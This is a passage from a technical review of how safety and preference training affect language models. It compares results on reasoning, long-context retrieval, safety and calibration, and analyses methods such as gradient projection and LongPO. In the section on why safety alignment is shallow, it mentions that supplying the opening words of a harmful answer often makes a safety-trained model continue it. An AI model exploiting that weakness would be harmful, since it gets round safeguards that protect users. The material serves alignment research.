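On Qwen, DPO reduced ability less than SFT did, but it also improved safety less. On Llama, DPO reduced ability about four times as much as SFT and improved safety less. Much of Llama's loss was in following precise formatting instructions, where its score fell from 67.3% to 41.2%. Its general knowledge score fell only from 71.1% to 66.2%. The Llama result is the strongest evidence in these studies that an objective with a penalty can increase the loss of ability, but the opposite result on Qwen shows that it doesn't always do so.

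Mixing in 10,000 general examples, a remedy similar to InstructGPT's, preserved both models' ability under DPO but reduced their safety. Qwen's average on the safety tests reached only 60.9%, and Llama's dropped to 56.5%, lower than before any safety training.

### Conflict between gradients

Why would learning to refuse affect mathematics at all? A common proposal is that the two tasks pull the same weights in opposite directions. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the safety loss and $g_r$ the gradient of the loss on reasoning or other general tasks. A small training step of size η moves the weights by $-\eta g_s$, which changes the general loss by approximately

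$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

If the inner product is negative, the step makes the model safer and worse at the general task. Dividing by the lengths of both gradients gives the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(g_s, g_r) = \frac{\langle g_s, g_r\rangle}{\|g_s\|\,\|g_r\|}$$

It is 0 when the gradients are perpendicular and −1 when they are exactly opposed.

If a model has two weights, and $g_r$ is (1, 0) and $g_s$ is (−1, 2), their inner product is −1 and their cosine is about −0.45. A step of size 0.1 then raises the general loss by about 0.1.

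SAVeR² removes the conflicting part of the safety gradient before each update. It looks for the vector closest to $g_s$ whose inner product with $g_r$ isn't negative. If the inner product is already zero or positive, that vector is $g_s$ itself. Otherwise SAVeR² subtracts the part of $g_s$ that lies along $g_r$, which leaves

$$g_s - \|g_s\|\cos(g_s, g_r)\,u, \qquad u = \frac{g_r}{\|g_r\|}$$

In the example, this gives (0, 2), which keeps 89% of the safety gradient's length and no longer raises the general loss. If $g_s$ had been (1, 2), SAVeR² would have left it unchanged, because that step helps both tasks.

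OGPSA, the method in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, uses a separate gradient for each ability it is meant to protect. It removes every part of the safety gradient that lies in the space these gradients span, including any part that would have helped, so it would turn (1, 2) into (0, 2) as well. The main experiments protected helpfulness and truthfulness, and 100 to 200 examples of each were enough to estimate the gradients.

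These corrections are exact only for infinitely small steps. Sun, Liu and colleagues prove that the rise in the general loss over a whole run is at most

$$\frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\, \|d_t\|^2$$

where $d_t$ is the combined gradient of the update at step *t*, $\eta_t$ is the step size and *L* limits how sharply the loss can curve. Halving the step size and doubling the number of steps halves this bound if the gradients stay the same length. The guarantee concerns the loss that supplies $g_r$, so an ability missing from the reasoning data has no protection. SAVeR² weakens the protection further by selecting the reasoning problems that conflict least with safety. This preserves more of the safety gradient but leaves out the problems most at risk.

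OGPSA's results are good but easy to overstate. For Qwen after SFT and DPO, it raised the ability average from 51.8% to 55.0%, with safety almost unchanged. For Llama under DPO alone, it raised ability from 40.4% to 49.2%, nearly the original level. Sun, Zhang and colleagues also report an "average gain", the mean relative change across all ten tests, which rose from 33.98% to 42.74% for Qwen after both stages. About 7.5 of those 8.8 points come from one test of obscure facts, where the score rose from 0.53% to 3.03%. The original Qwen scored only 3.33% on that test, so a small absolute change produces a large relative one. The rise in the instruction-following score, from 51.9% to 64.0%, is more convincing evidence of improvement.

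This success may not show that conflict causes the tax, because removing part of a gradient also shortens the update, which could protect ability by itself. Removing an equally large part of the gradient in random directions would be a useful control. The benefit on the test of obscure facts disappeared when the researchers computed the protected directions once and never updated them, which favours the proposed mechanism. The evidence for the projection in SAVeR² is weaker. Without the projection, the 7B model solved about 12 fewer of 500 mathematics problems and 2 fewer of 166 programming problems.

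### Conflict in particular attention heads

A language model contains hundreds of attention heads, components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Cai and colleagues asked whether safety training does most of its damage in a few of them. They gave each head *h* a score before training:

$$C(h) = \frac{1 - \cos(g_s, g_r)}{2}\; \exp\big(\tilde H_{\mathrm{gen}} - \tilde H_{\mathrm{safe}}\big)$$

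The cosine uses only that head's weights. They calculated $\tilde H_{\mathrm{gen}}$ by switching off each head, measuring how much the model's general accuracy changed, and ranking the heads by that change from 0 to 1. $\tilde H_{\mathrm{safe}}$ ranks the heads in the same way by the change in the model's refusals. A high score therefore means the gradients conflict and the head matters more for general ability than for safety.

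They then fine-tuned three models on 10,000 examples, half of them harmless, adjusting either all the attention heads or a quarter of them. The training changed only the query weights, which help determine which earlier tokens a head draws on. The table shows accuracy on grade-school mathematics, averaged over three runs.

| Heads trained | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
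| None | 91.0 | 87.4 | 27.8 |
| All | 24.2 | 20.8 | 11.6 |
| Quarter with the highest scores | 36.2 | 68.8 | 19.0 |
| Random quarter | 71.4 | 75.7 | 19.4 |
| Quarter with the lowest scores | 83.8 | 77.2 | 18.8 |

On Qwen, the mathematics score was much higher after training the low-scoring quarter of heads than after training the high-scoring quarter. Training the low-scoring quarter also improved safety slightly more, so the better mathematics score didn't come from weaker safety training. The difference in mathematics scores was modest on Llama and absent on Mistral, but Mistral's general knowledge score was 47.6% after training the low-scoring quarter and 27.8% after training the high-scoring quarter.

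Cai and colleagues report a strong correlation between their score and the ability lost per unit of safety gained. Each correlation is calculated from four points, one for each quarter of the heads. They also say that neither gradient conflict alone nor head importance alone predicted this loss. The cosine may contribute little to the score. If it is 0.05 in one head and −0.05 in another, the formula's first factor changes only from 0.475 to 0.525, while the exponential can vary from 0.37 to 2.72. The map of "conflict" may therefore mostly show which heads general ability depends on.

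Removing the conflicting part of the gradient had mixed effects. When all the heads were trained, it raised Qwen's mathematics score from 24.2% to 88.2% but lowered its average on the safety tests from 88.7% to 77.0%. When only a random quarter of the heads were trained, it lowered the mathematics score from 71.4% to 36.2%. Conflict between gradients may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't reliably predict the effect of removing it.

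### Why a cosine near zero is hard to read

The cosine between two random vectors in *d* dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. In two dimensions, random vectors often point in similar or opposite directions. For a model with 7 billion weights, the standard deviation is about 0.000012, so almost any pair of random vectors is very nearly perpendicular, an effect called concentration of measure.

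A measured cosine of −0.001 would therefore be more than 80 standard deviations from chance, although it looks like no conflict. Such statistical significance is almost no guide to practical importance, since removing the conflicting part would change the length of the safety gradient by less than one part in a million. However, the harm from a step also depends on the lengths of the gradients, and small harms add up if they are in the same direction for thousands of steps.

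Noise moves the measured cosine even closer to zero. A gradient from a small batch combines the gradient for the whole dataset with random variation from the choice of examples. Suppose the true directions have a cosine of −0.5 but make up only a tenth of the length of each measured gradient. The expected measured cosine is then −0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1, or −0.005, so a substantial conflict would look negligible. Averaging over billions of weights can also hide a strong conflict in a few important ones.

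*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) dealt with the problem by measuring the cosine over only the 1,000 weights that alignment had changed most within a given part of the network. The paper studied how training on harmless tasks makes a model less safe, which is the reverse of the safety tax, and tested whether the gradients pointed back towards the model's state before alignment. In one part of Qwen's last layer, the cosine was 0.119 for examples with the largest gradients and 0.104 for those with medium-sized gradients. The corresponding figures for Llama were 0.104 and 0.102, and the middle layers of both models showed no effect. The cosine between random vectors with 1,000 dimensions has a standard deviation of about 0.03.

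The length of an example's gradient predicted the damage to safety better than its direction did. After training on the harmless examples with the largest gradients, attacks on Qwen succeeded 18.4% of the time, compared with 5.8% after training on the same number of examples with medium-sized gradients and 2.1% before training. Many of the large-gradient examples were tasks with very short answers, which clashed with the model's wordy style. Clipping the gradients to a maximum length was not enough to prevent the damage. Like the experiments with rewritten refusals, these results suggest that the damage comes from a mismatch between the training text and the model's usual way of writing. Here too, the training did not penalise any outputs.

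## Long contexts: what each training stage does to them

Most of the tests so far used short prompts, but people who worry about coherence usually have long contexts in mind. The most direct evidence comes from a developer that tested two models on long inputs after every training stage. Performance collapsed when the models learned to imitate short examples. Preference training came later and mostly raised the scores.

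### Long inputs and long reasoning

A context can be long because the user supplies a long text, such as a contract or a codebase, or because the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning about a short question. In the first case, the model usually writes a short answer, and the main difficulty is finding and using distant information. In the second, the model must also build on text that it sampled itself, including any mistakes. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reason, the less consistent their errors become. The search agents that collapsed during reinforcement learning faced both difficulties.

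RULER and HELMET are the most relevant benchmarks for long inputs here. RULER has 13 synthetic tasks, which include finding a planted fact (a "needle in a haystack"), following a chain of variable assignments, counting words and answering questions. Because software generates the tests, researchers can set the same kind of task at 8,000 tokens or 256,000. HELMET covers seven categories of more practical work, such as summarising documents, so its scores depend more on how well the model writes its answer.

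### Apertus 1.5, stage by stage

Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026), in *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report*, describe two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, from a group of Swiss public institutions that publishes its training data and recipes as well as the weights. After the main part of pretraining, the models went through these stages:

1. Context extension lengthened the context window in four steps, from 8,192 tokens to 262,144.
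2. Short-context SFT used sequences of up to 16,384 tokens.
3. Long-context SFT used sequences of up to 262,144 tokens.
4. Reinforcement learning rewarded answers that a program could check, mainly in mathematics, code and instruction following.
5. DPO used pairs of the model's own answers. The 8B model wrote 12 answers to each prompt, and a judge model's favourite became the chosen response and its least favourite the rejected one.
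6. Self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO) aligned the 8B model with a published charter of values. A judge model commented on each of the model's answers, and training moved the model towards the probabilities it would have given that answer after reading the comments.

The 70B model's DPO stage began with a fixed set of answers from other models, because starting with the model's own answers made its responses short and brittle. The table gives scores at the longest setting of each benchmark.

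| After | RULER at 256K, 8B | RULER at 256K, 70B | HELMET at 128K, 8B | HELMET at 128K, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context extension (base model) | 54.8 | 51.0 | 36.5 | 37.8 |
| Short-context SFT | 8.3 | 12.0 | 8.7 | 28.7 |
| Long-context SFT | 44.9 | 43.9 | 21.1 | 35.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 48.8 | 45.0 | 19.7 | 34.7 |
| DPO | 50.4 | 45.6 | 23.1 | 42.1 |
| SDPO | 50.5 | – | 23.1 | – |

Short-context SFT, which penalises no outputs, caused nearly all the damage, and the damage grew with context length. On RULER, the 8B model lost 3 to 4 points at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens, lengths within the SFT sequences, but 19 points at 32,000 and 43 at 128,000. The 70B model held up until 64,000 tokens, lost 8 points at 128,000 and then collapsed. Its learning rate was a sixth of the 8B model's, so its size may not be why it held up at longer contexts.

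Long-context SFT restored about four fifths of what the 8B model had lost on RULER at the longest setting, but under half of what it had lost on HELMET. The long-text training examples were tasks in counting words, restoring the order of shuffled sections and finding planted facts. RULER also tests word counting and finding planted facts, so its scores probably overstate how much general ability the model recovered.

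Between the end of long-context SFT and the end of DPO, scores rose at every length on both benchmarks and at both model sizes, by 1 to 6 points on RULER and 2 to 9 on HELMET. Reinforcement learning alone raised RULER scores at the longest setting but lowered HELMET scores at 128,000 tokens by 1.4 points for the 8B model and 0.7 for the 70B. Each stage was run once, so differences that small could be noise. SDPO changed no score by more than a point.

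Neither the reinforcement learning stage nor the DPO stage used long documents, and Xu and colleagues suggest that gains on short contexts carry over to long ones. Some of the gain may come from better answers rather than better use of distant text. During these stages, the 8B model's HELMET score rose by 5.6 points at 8,000 tokens but by only 2.0 at 128,000. The 70B model's answers shrank to an average of 253 tokens after reinforcement learning, and DPO brought them back to 495. Answer length could affect HELMET scores, because Xu and colleagues scored part of the benchmark by word overlap with a reference text.

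The stages also differed greatly in size. The 8B model's short-context SFT used about 159 billion tokens. Its DPO stage used 242,688 prompts, with each prompt and each answer capped at 2,048 tokens, for a total of at most about 2 billion tokens. DPO's learning rate was also a twelfth of SFT's. These results are therefore good evidence that normal amounts of preference training don't damage the use of long inputs, but they can't show what would happen with as much preference training as SFT.

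Without tests after each stage, the developers could easily have blamed the wrong one. The 8B model's RULER score at the longest setting fell only slightly overall, from 54.8 before post-training to 50.5 at the end, but it collapsed and recovered in between. In the same tests, OLMo 3 7B, another open model, scored 62.4 at 64,000 tokens as a base model and 26.1 after all its post-training. We can't tell from those two scores which stage caused the drop.

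SDPO seemed to damage the 70B model's mathematical ability, so the developers left it out of the release. They then traced the damage to tokenizer settings that differed between the DPO and SDPO runs. After they fixed the settings, training was stable and most abilities hardly changed.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues also used SFT to train the 8B model to imitate long, written-out reasoning. Mathematics scores rose by 7 to 18 points when the model reasoned before answering, but scores on two instruction-following tests fell by 12 to 14, mostly because about a quarter of its reasoning turned into repetition and never finished. In the released models' training, the preference alignment stage cut degenerate outputs from 1.7% to 0.6% for the 8B model and from 10.6% to 3.3% for the 70B. It also raised their average scores with reasoning switched on, by 4.2 and 6.6 points, though it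 trained them only with reasoning switched off.

### How imitation can shorten a model's reach

Why would copying short examples make a model worse at finding a fact 200,000 tokens back? Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, trace the problem to the weights that decide where the model looks. In each attention head, the current position *t* has a query vector $q_t$, and every position *s* up to and including *t* has a key vector $k_s$ and a value vector $v_s$. The attention score and the resulting weight are

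$$e_{ts} = \frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad A_{ts} = \frac{\exp(e_{ts})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(e_{tu})}$$

where *d* is the length of the vectors in numbers. The head's output is the average of the values, weighted by *A*. Queries and keys therefore determine where the head looks, and values determine what it takes from there. The gradient of the loss *L* with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{ts}} = A_{ts}\; G_t \cdot (v_s - \bar v_t)$$

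where $G_t$ is the gradient with respect to the head's output and $\bar v_t$ is that output, the weighted average value. The gradient contains the attention weight itself. If a nearby token has a weight of 0.2 and a distant one has 0.0001, and the other factors are equal, the nearby token's score gets 2,000 times as much gradient. The same query and key matrices serve every distance, so updates that sharpen attention to nearby text also change attention to distant text, and almost nothing in the training signal corrects the change.

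Zhou and colleagues prove that for step-by-step reasoning text the average gradient at distance τ is at most $C e^{-\tau/W}$, where *C* is a constant and $W = -1/\log\rho$. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the text's dependence on earlier tokens fades. If ρ is 0.99, *W* is about 100 tokens, and the bound at a distance of 1,000 tokens is less than a twenty-thousandth of its value at distance zero.

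The proof treats reasoning as a chain of hidden states in which each state depends only on the one before, and each token only on the current state. Mathematical arguments often return to a definition from much earlier, which fits that assumption poorly. The proof also assumes that the chain is statistically the same when run backwards, which is true of few derivations. Zhou and colleagues' measurements don't fit the theory well either. Repetition of tokens persisted over about 172 tokens in reasoning text but only 115 in general prose, so by this measure dependencies extend further in reasoning text. The researchers also observed the fading gradient in pretraining, which makes it harder to explain why reasoning examples in particular should do harm.

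Zhou and colleagues' experiments are more convincing. They mainly used HypeNet, a family of hybrid-attention models in which most layers compress everything the model has read into a fixed-size summary and only a few keep full attention. Retrieval depends heavily on those few layers, which may make hybrids more fragile than ordinary transformers. The table shows how often HypeNet-9B found a planted fact in 256,000 tokens on two of RULER's needle tests. "Restored" means the researchers put the query and key weights from before training back into the full-attention layers and left everything else as trained.

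| SFT examples | Single-2, trained | Single-2, restored | Single-3, trained | Single-3, restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | – | 52.0% | – |
| Mathematical reasoning | 9.4% | 19.6% | 22.8% | 42.6% |
| Coding reasoning | 22.4% | 45.0% | 40.6% | 61.2% |
| Ordinary instructions | 78.4% | 78.6% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

Ordinary instruction tuning improved retrieval, so SFT alone doesn't explain the losses. But the datasets differ in subject and style as well as in whether they contain reasoning, so the comparison doesn't prove that reasoning is the cause. At 32,000 tokens, training on the mathematical examples improved HypeNet-9B's retrieval on both tests, and the losses appeared only at greater distances.

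After mathematical training, restoring the weights recovered about two thirds of the loss on Single-3 but less than a fifth on Single-2. At 128,000 tokens, it recovered about half on each. Restoring the weights lowered accuracy on MATH-500 only slightly, from 39.8% to 37.6%, still far above the 17.6% before training. In the 2-billion-parameter version, restoring the value weights instead made retrieval worse on Single-2, which supports the claim that most of the damage is in the queries and keys.

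In at least one exception, HypeNet-5B's score on Single-3 rose from 75.2% to 91.4% after training on coding reasoning, and restoring the old weights lowered it to 79.4%.

Xu and colleagues similarly attribute the collapse of Apertus to attention drifting towards local patterns. Apertus isn't a hybrid, however. Its SFT data mixed ordinary instructions with reasoning and a large amount of image data, so it's unclear which part caused the collapse. The gradient formula also doesn't require an imitation loss. A preference loss on short texts sends its gradient through the same attention weights, and could in principle cause the same drift if training went on long enough.

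### Where in a response the pressure falls

Distance matters in another way when training scores a whole response at once. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, works out mathematically which positions in a response feel the pressure. The objective is RLHF's, with harm to minimise in place of reward to maximise. Harm is a score between 0 and 1 for the complete response, and the KL penalty holds the model near its base version. Let $h_t$ be the expected harm once the model has written its first *t* tokens. Young shows that the gradient of the expected harm is a sum over positions, in which position *t* contributes

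$$\mathbb{E}_{y_{<t}}\Big[\mathrm{Cov}\big(h_t,\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

The derivation splits the final harm score into its overall average plus the change in expected harm from each token. Changes from earlier tokens are fixed before the model picks token *t*, and changes from later tokens average to zero whatever it picks, so only the change at position *t* remains.

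Suppose a response to a dangerous request can open with "Sure" or "Sorry", each with a probability of 0.5, and the expected harm is 0.9 after "Sure" and 0 after "Sorry". The derivative of the expected harm with respect to the logit of "Sure" is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 0.225. Forty words into a harmful answer, two equally likely tokens might lead to expected harms of 0.90 and 0.88, which gives a derivative of only 0.005. If the opening fully determines the expected harm, the derivative is zero at every later position. Young calls the point where this happens the harm horizon.

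This fits a 2025 finding by Qi and colleagues that safety-trained models differ from their base models mostly in the first few tokens of a response. It would also explain why an attacker who supplies the opening words of a harmful answer can often get the model to continue.

The theorem has several limits. Young assumes that the harm score is fixed and known, and analyses one response to one prompt, which leaves out conversations with several turns. The zero also holds only on average, so GRPO's answer-wide advantages still give late positions noisy pushes, which would cancel only over many samples. DPO on a fixed set of pairs pushes on every token of both responses. Because a transformer uses the same weights at every position, training on the opening can also shift later text. Young proves that such shifts beyond the horizon are unrelated to harm, but they could still affect quality.

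The formula applies to any score for a whole response, so the gradient need not be largest near the start. In a mathematical solution, a slip near the end can decide whether the answer is right, and the gradient is then large there. Training is shallow in tasks where the opening decides the score, such as refusing.

Young's analysis offers a simpler explanation than the suppression hypothesis for bad behaviour that appears late in a response. Training may never have changed what the model does at that point, so the behaviour need not have been building up under pressure. On this analysis, stronger penalties would leave the model's ability to recover from a harmful opening roughly where it was in the base model, rather than backfire.

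Young's remedy is to penalise the model, at every position after a harmful opening, for failing to turn back towards a refusal. In the ideal solution, this adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of turning back. If the base model has a 1% chance of turning back at some position, adding 5 raises it to 60%. If the penalty instead shrinks by 1% per token, the same 1% rises to only about 6% at the hundredth token. Young reports no experiments, and notes that pushing the model further from its base distribution may reduce its fluency or knowledge.

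### Using preference pairs to lengthen a model's reach

Some researchers use preference training to improve performance on long inputs. In *LongPO*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) observe that a model often answers a question well when it sees only the relevant passage and badly when it sees the whole document. They pick a passage of up to 32,000 tokens from a long document and have the model write a question about it. The model then answers twice, once from the passage and once from the full document. They train the model with the passage-based answer as the chosen response and the document-based answer as the rejected one, using the full document as the prompt for both.

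LongPO changes DPO's scores in one respect. It compares the trained model's probability, given the full document $x_L$, with the original model's probability given only the passage $x_S$:

$$r(y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x_L)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x_S)}$$

Chen and colleagues also add an imitation term over the document and the chosen answers, and removing it made long-context performance markedly worse. For comparison, they trained the same model on the same data with ordinary SFT on the chosen answers and with DPO. The table shows averages for Mistral-7B on three tasks from ∞Bench, with inputs of over 100,000 tokens, and on RULER, excluding its word-counting tasks.

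| Training at 128K | ∞Bench | RULER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 66.4 |
| SFT | 30.0 | 73.2 |
| DPO | 25.6 | 65.6 |
| LongPO | 39.3 | 86.1 |

LongPO left short-context ability almost unchanged. Mistral's MMLU score rose from 59.2% to 60.0%, and was still 59.5% after two more rounds of training extended its context to 512,000 tokens. Chen and colleagues report that SFT and DPO each lowered scores on most short-context tasks by 10 to 20 points. A second model, Qwen2.5-7B, improved from 24.5 to 75.4 on the full RULER test at 128,000 tokens. Its MMLU score fell from 74.3% to 73.6%, and its score on science questions fell from 67.2% to 65.7%.

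DPO did worse than SFT on both long-context benchmarks. The penalty on rejected answers may not be the cause, because the two runs also differed in learning rate, which was 40 times as high for SFT. LongPO penalises the same rejected answers as DPO, at the same learning rate, and did far better than both DPO and SFT.

Chen and colleagues credit the new reference with protecting short-context ability, because it ties the model to what it does well. But the reference probabilities are constants in the printed loss, so changing them affects only how strongly training pushes on a pair of answers, not the direction of the push. DPO's margin starts at zero, which gives a weight of 0.5. LongPO's margin starts below zero, because each answer is presumably less likely under the input that didn't produce it. If each answer's log-probability differs by 20 between the two inputs and β is 0.1, the margin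 starts at −4 and the weight at 0.98. LongPO therefore seems to push harder than DPO at first, both against the rejected answer and for the chosen one, yet it did less damage. This makes it hard to blame the damage from DPO on the strength of its penalty, but it leaves LongPO's advantage only partly explained.

Sun, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *SoLoPO*, separate the two skills that a long document demands, finding the relevant text and reasoning about it. Their method runs ordinary preference training on short inputs that contain only the relevant text. A second term then asks the model to score the chosen answer equally whether it sees the short input or the long one. For DPO, the size of the mismatch is

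$$\big|\,\beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{short}}) - \beta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x_{\mathrm{long}})\,\big|$$

If β is 0.1 and the chosen answer has a log-probability of −20 given the short input and −35 given the long one, the mismatch is 1.5, and training pushes it towards zero. This amounts to training directly for one kind of coherence, since irrelevant text should not change the answer. Sun, Liao and colleagues prove that the short-input loss and a penalty on the mismatch together put an upper limit on the long-input preference loss. The proof assumes that telling a better answer from a worse one is never easier with the long input than with the short one.

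The rejected answer appears only with the short input, so SoLoPO never directly penalises an answer to a long document. The model could in principle close the gap by making the chosen answer less likely given the short input, which would be a new way for likelihood displacement to arise. Sun, Liao and colleagues nevertheless trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on questions that combine several facts, and report that it did better on long-context question answering than after the usual preference training, without losing short-context ability. With inputs of 9,000 tokens, training also took 52% less time than with DPO.

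### The comparison nobody in these studies made

None of these papers trains one model with and without penalised outputs, holds everything else fixed, and then tests how it reasons over a long context. LongPO's runs with SFT and DPO come closest, but their learning rates differ. The tests also mostly measure whether a model can find information and give a short answer, so a model could score well even if, late in a long argument, it contradicts something it established near the beginning. Apertus has reasoning scores from before and after preference training, but these are averages and don't show whether the model would reach the same conclusion if it worked through the same long document again.

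## Released models and user reports

Some developers, including those of Apertus, publish a checkpoint after every training stage, so anyone can test the same model before and after preference training, at sizes and with recipes that matter in practice. But developers choose their recipes by test scores, so they would probably not release a model that preference training had seriously damaged.

### Tülu 3 at three sizes

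*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) applied SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning to Llama 3.1 base models of three sizes. Its version of DPO divides each response's score by the response's length. The table gives percentages after each stage, in that order.

| Test | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 65.9 → 68.7 → 68.2 | 78.9 → 83.3 → 83.1 | 84.4 → 86.6 → 87.0 |
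| Obscure facts (PopQA) | 29.3 → 29.3 → 29.1 | 48.6 → 46.3 → 46.5 | 55.7 → 55.4 → 55.5 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 46.8 → 56.1 → 55.0 | 55.7 → 67.9 → 67.6 | – |
| Mixed reasoning (BigBenchHard) | 69.7 → 68.7 → 69.0 | 82.6 → 84.8 → 85.0 | 88.0 → 88.8 → 88.6 |
| Reading comprehension (DROP) | 61.3 → 62.5 → 62.6 | 77.2 → 74.1 → 74.3 | – |
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 31.5 → 42.0 → 43.7 | 53.7 → 62.3 → 63.0 | 63.4 → 59.9 → 67.3 |
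| Grade-school mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.2 → 84.3 → 87.6 | 91.1 → 93.5 → 93.5 | 93.6 → 94.2 → 95.5 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 86.2 → 83.9 → 83.9 | 92.9 → 92.4 → 92.4 | 95.7 → 97.2 → 95.9 |
| Programming, stricter (HumanEval+) | 81.4 → 78.6 → 79.2 | 87.3 → 88.4 → 88.0 | 93.3 → 93.9 → 92.9 |
| Precise instructions (IFEval) | 72.8 → 81.1 → 82.4 | 82.1 → 82.6 → 83.2 | 82.4 → 85.0 → 86.0 |
| Chat quality (AlpacaEval 2) | 12.4 → 33.5 → 34.5 | 26.3 → 49.6 → 49.8 | 30.4 → 49.8 → 51.4 |
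| Safety, average of six tests | 93.1 → 87.2 → 85.5 | 94.4 → 89.0 → 88.3 | 87.7 → 85.5 → 86.7 |

DPO's largest gains were on AlpacaEval 2, which measures roughly what preference pairs train a model to do. When that test and the safety average are excluded, DPO raised the mean score by 3.4 points at 8B, about 2.5 at 70B and 0.6 at 405B.

The 8B model also lost 2 to 3 points on the programming tests, the 70B model lost 3 points on reading comprehension, and the 405B model lost 3.5 points on competition mathematics. Reinforcement learning more than made up for the 405B model's loss. No ability test had lower scores at all three sizes, so these losses look more like noise or quirks of the data than a general harm from penalising answers. The programming tests also count a problem as solved if any of ten attempts works, so a model can lose points just because its attempts have become more alike.

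### A length limit that reverses the result

Limite 1B is a small language model for mathematics that writes tens of thousands of tokens before answering. Prignano, Cirillo and colleagues (2026, *Limite 1B*) first trained it to match the token probabilities of a stronger model (distillation). They then ran DPO on 17,920 pairs of responses, followed by the first of three rounds of reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the chosen responses and a 0.6-billion-parameter one wrote the rejected responses. After DPO, accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition rose from 77.08% to 80.52%.

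The developers tested each checkpoint on seven sets of problems, once with a limit of about 65,000 tokens and once with a limit of about 131,000. The table shows accuracy after distillation, DPO and the first round of reinforcement learning.

| Test | 65,000-token limit | 131,000-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 77.08 → 80.52 → 85.62 | 79.58 → 87.29 → 85.42 |
| AIME 2026 | 81.67 → 83.54 → 87.50 | 81.77 → 91.25 → 88.54 |
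| HMMT 2025 | 70.42 → 76.15 → 80.73 | 72.40 → 81.77 → 81.98 |
| HMMT 2026 | 64.68 → 62.41 → 73.01 | 66.48 → 74.15 → 72.16 |
| APEX Shortlist | 23.27 → 21.81 → 33.44 | 25.33 → 34.51 → 35.17 |
| BeyondAIME | 57.16 → 52.25 → 65.28 | 59.41 → 66.03 → 66.03 |
| ArXivMath | 20.08 → 15.39 → 25.08 | 20.47 → 24.69 → 26.09 |

With the shorter limit, DPO seems to have harmed the model on four of the seven tests, and reinforcement learning seems to have rescued it. With the longer limit, DPO improved every score by 4 to 9 points and reinforcement learning hardly changed accuracy. The likely reason is length. DPO made the answers 19% to 59% longer, so the shorter limit cut off more of them before they reached a result. Reinforcement learning then shortened them by 35% to 48%. (The runs at the two limits also differed in how many answers the software generated at once.)

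After DPO, the answers averaged between 33,000 and 65,000 tokens, so this is evidence about long reasoning as well as ordinary ability. Training that penalised rejected responses left the model better at reaching correct conclusions in very long answers. The improvement may come from the chosen responses, since there was no run without the rejected ones.

Tests of a released model can also miss instability that occurred during training. Prignano and colleagues used learning rates ten to twenty times the usual level and, in the first round, about 19 updates per batch of answers. The reward collapsed at the end of each of the first two rounds of reinforcement learning, and the developers continued from checkpoints saved before the collapse. The final model still scored 94.01% on AIME 2026.

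*Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) measured how often models failed to recall information from their prompt. In OLMo 2 7B, failures fell from 194 in 400 for the base model to 58 after SFT, 49 after DPO and 48 after reinforcement learning. But in a version of OLMo 3 that went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning on code, recall in one setting fell from 59% to 51% over 2,400 steps. A probe of the network's activations showed no matching decline, so the model may have kept the information but used it less. This was a single run on a narrow kind of training, though long-context users would notice a loss of this sort.

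### The preference stage is not the safety stage

Safety was the only score that fell at every size of Tülu 3 after DPO, even though the pool of preference prompts included about 64,000 on safety and refusal. OLMo 3 shows the same pattern. Its two main branches are Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) tested the 7B checkpoints on harmful requests from two benchmarks, with another model judging the answers. The table shows the percentage of unsafe answers.

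| After | Instruct, SORRY-Bench | Instruct, AILuminate | Think, SORRY-Bench | Think, AILuminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 39.0 | 35.4 | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| DPO | 5.3 | 8.9 | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.9 | 9.8 | 7.6 | 15.3 |

When Latif and colleagues ran the Instruct SFT checkpoint a second time with the same settings, its rates were 3.9% and 5.4%, compared with 3.0% and 4.8% the first time. The rise on SORRY-Bench in the Instruct branch, about ten answers out of 436, is therefore weak evidence. The rises of over four points on AILuminate's 1,200 prompts are stronger evidence.

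Most of the safety gain here came from imitation, as in the Safety Tax experiment, and DPO reversed a little of it. OLMo 3's preference pairs follow the same general recipe as Limite's, in which a stronger model writes the chosen response and a weaker one writes the rejected response. Such pairs teach a model to write like the stronger one, whether or not that means refusing. The likelihood displacement that Razin and colleagues observed between similar refusals could also contribute. Preference training and safety training are not interchangeable, and a user who blames a model's faults on refusals may be blaming a different training stage from the one that penalised its answers.

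Even the base checkpoint isn't a clean baseline. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes adding instructions and written-out reasoning to the last part of pretraining because doing so raised the base model's average score from 48.8 to 50.7 in a test run.

### Confidence that no longer matches accuracy

OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 is the best-known early record of RLHF making a model's calibration much worse while barely changing its exam scores. On the multiple-choice parts of the exams, the base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model averaged 74.0%.

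A model is well calibrated if, among the answers to which it assigns a probability of 80%, about 80% are right. To measure this, researchers sort *N* answers into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

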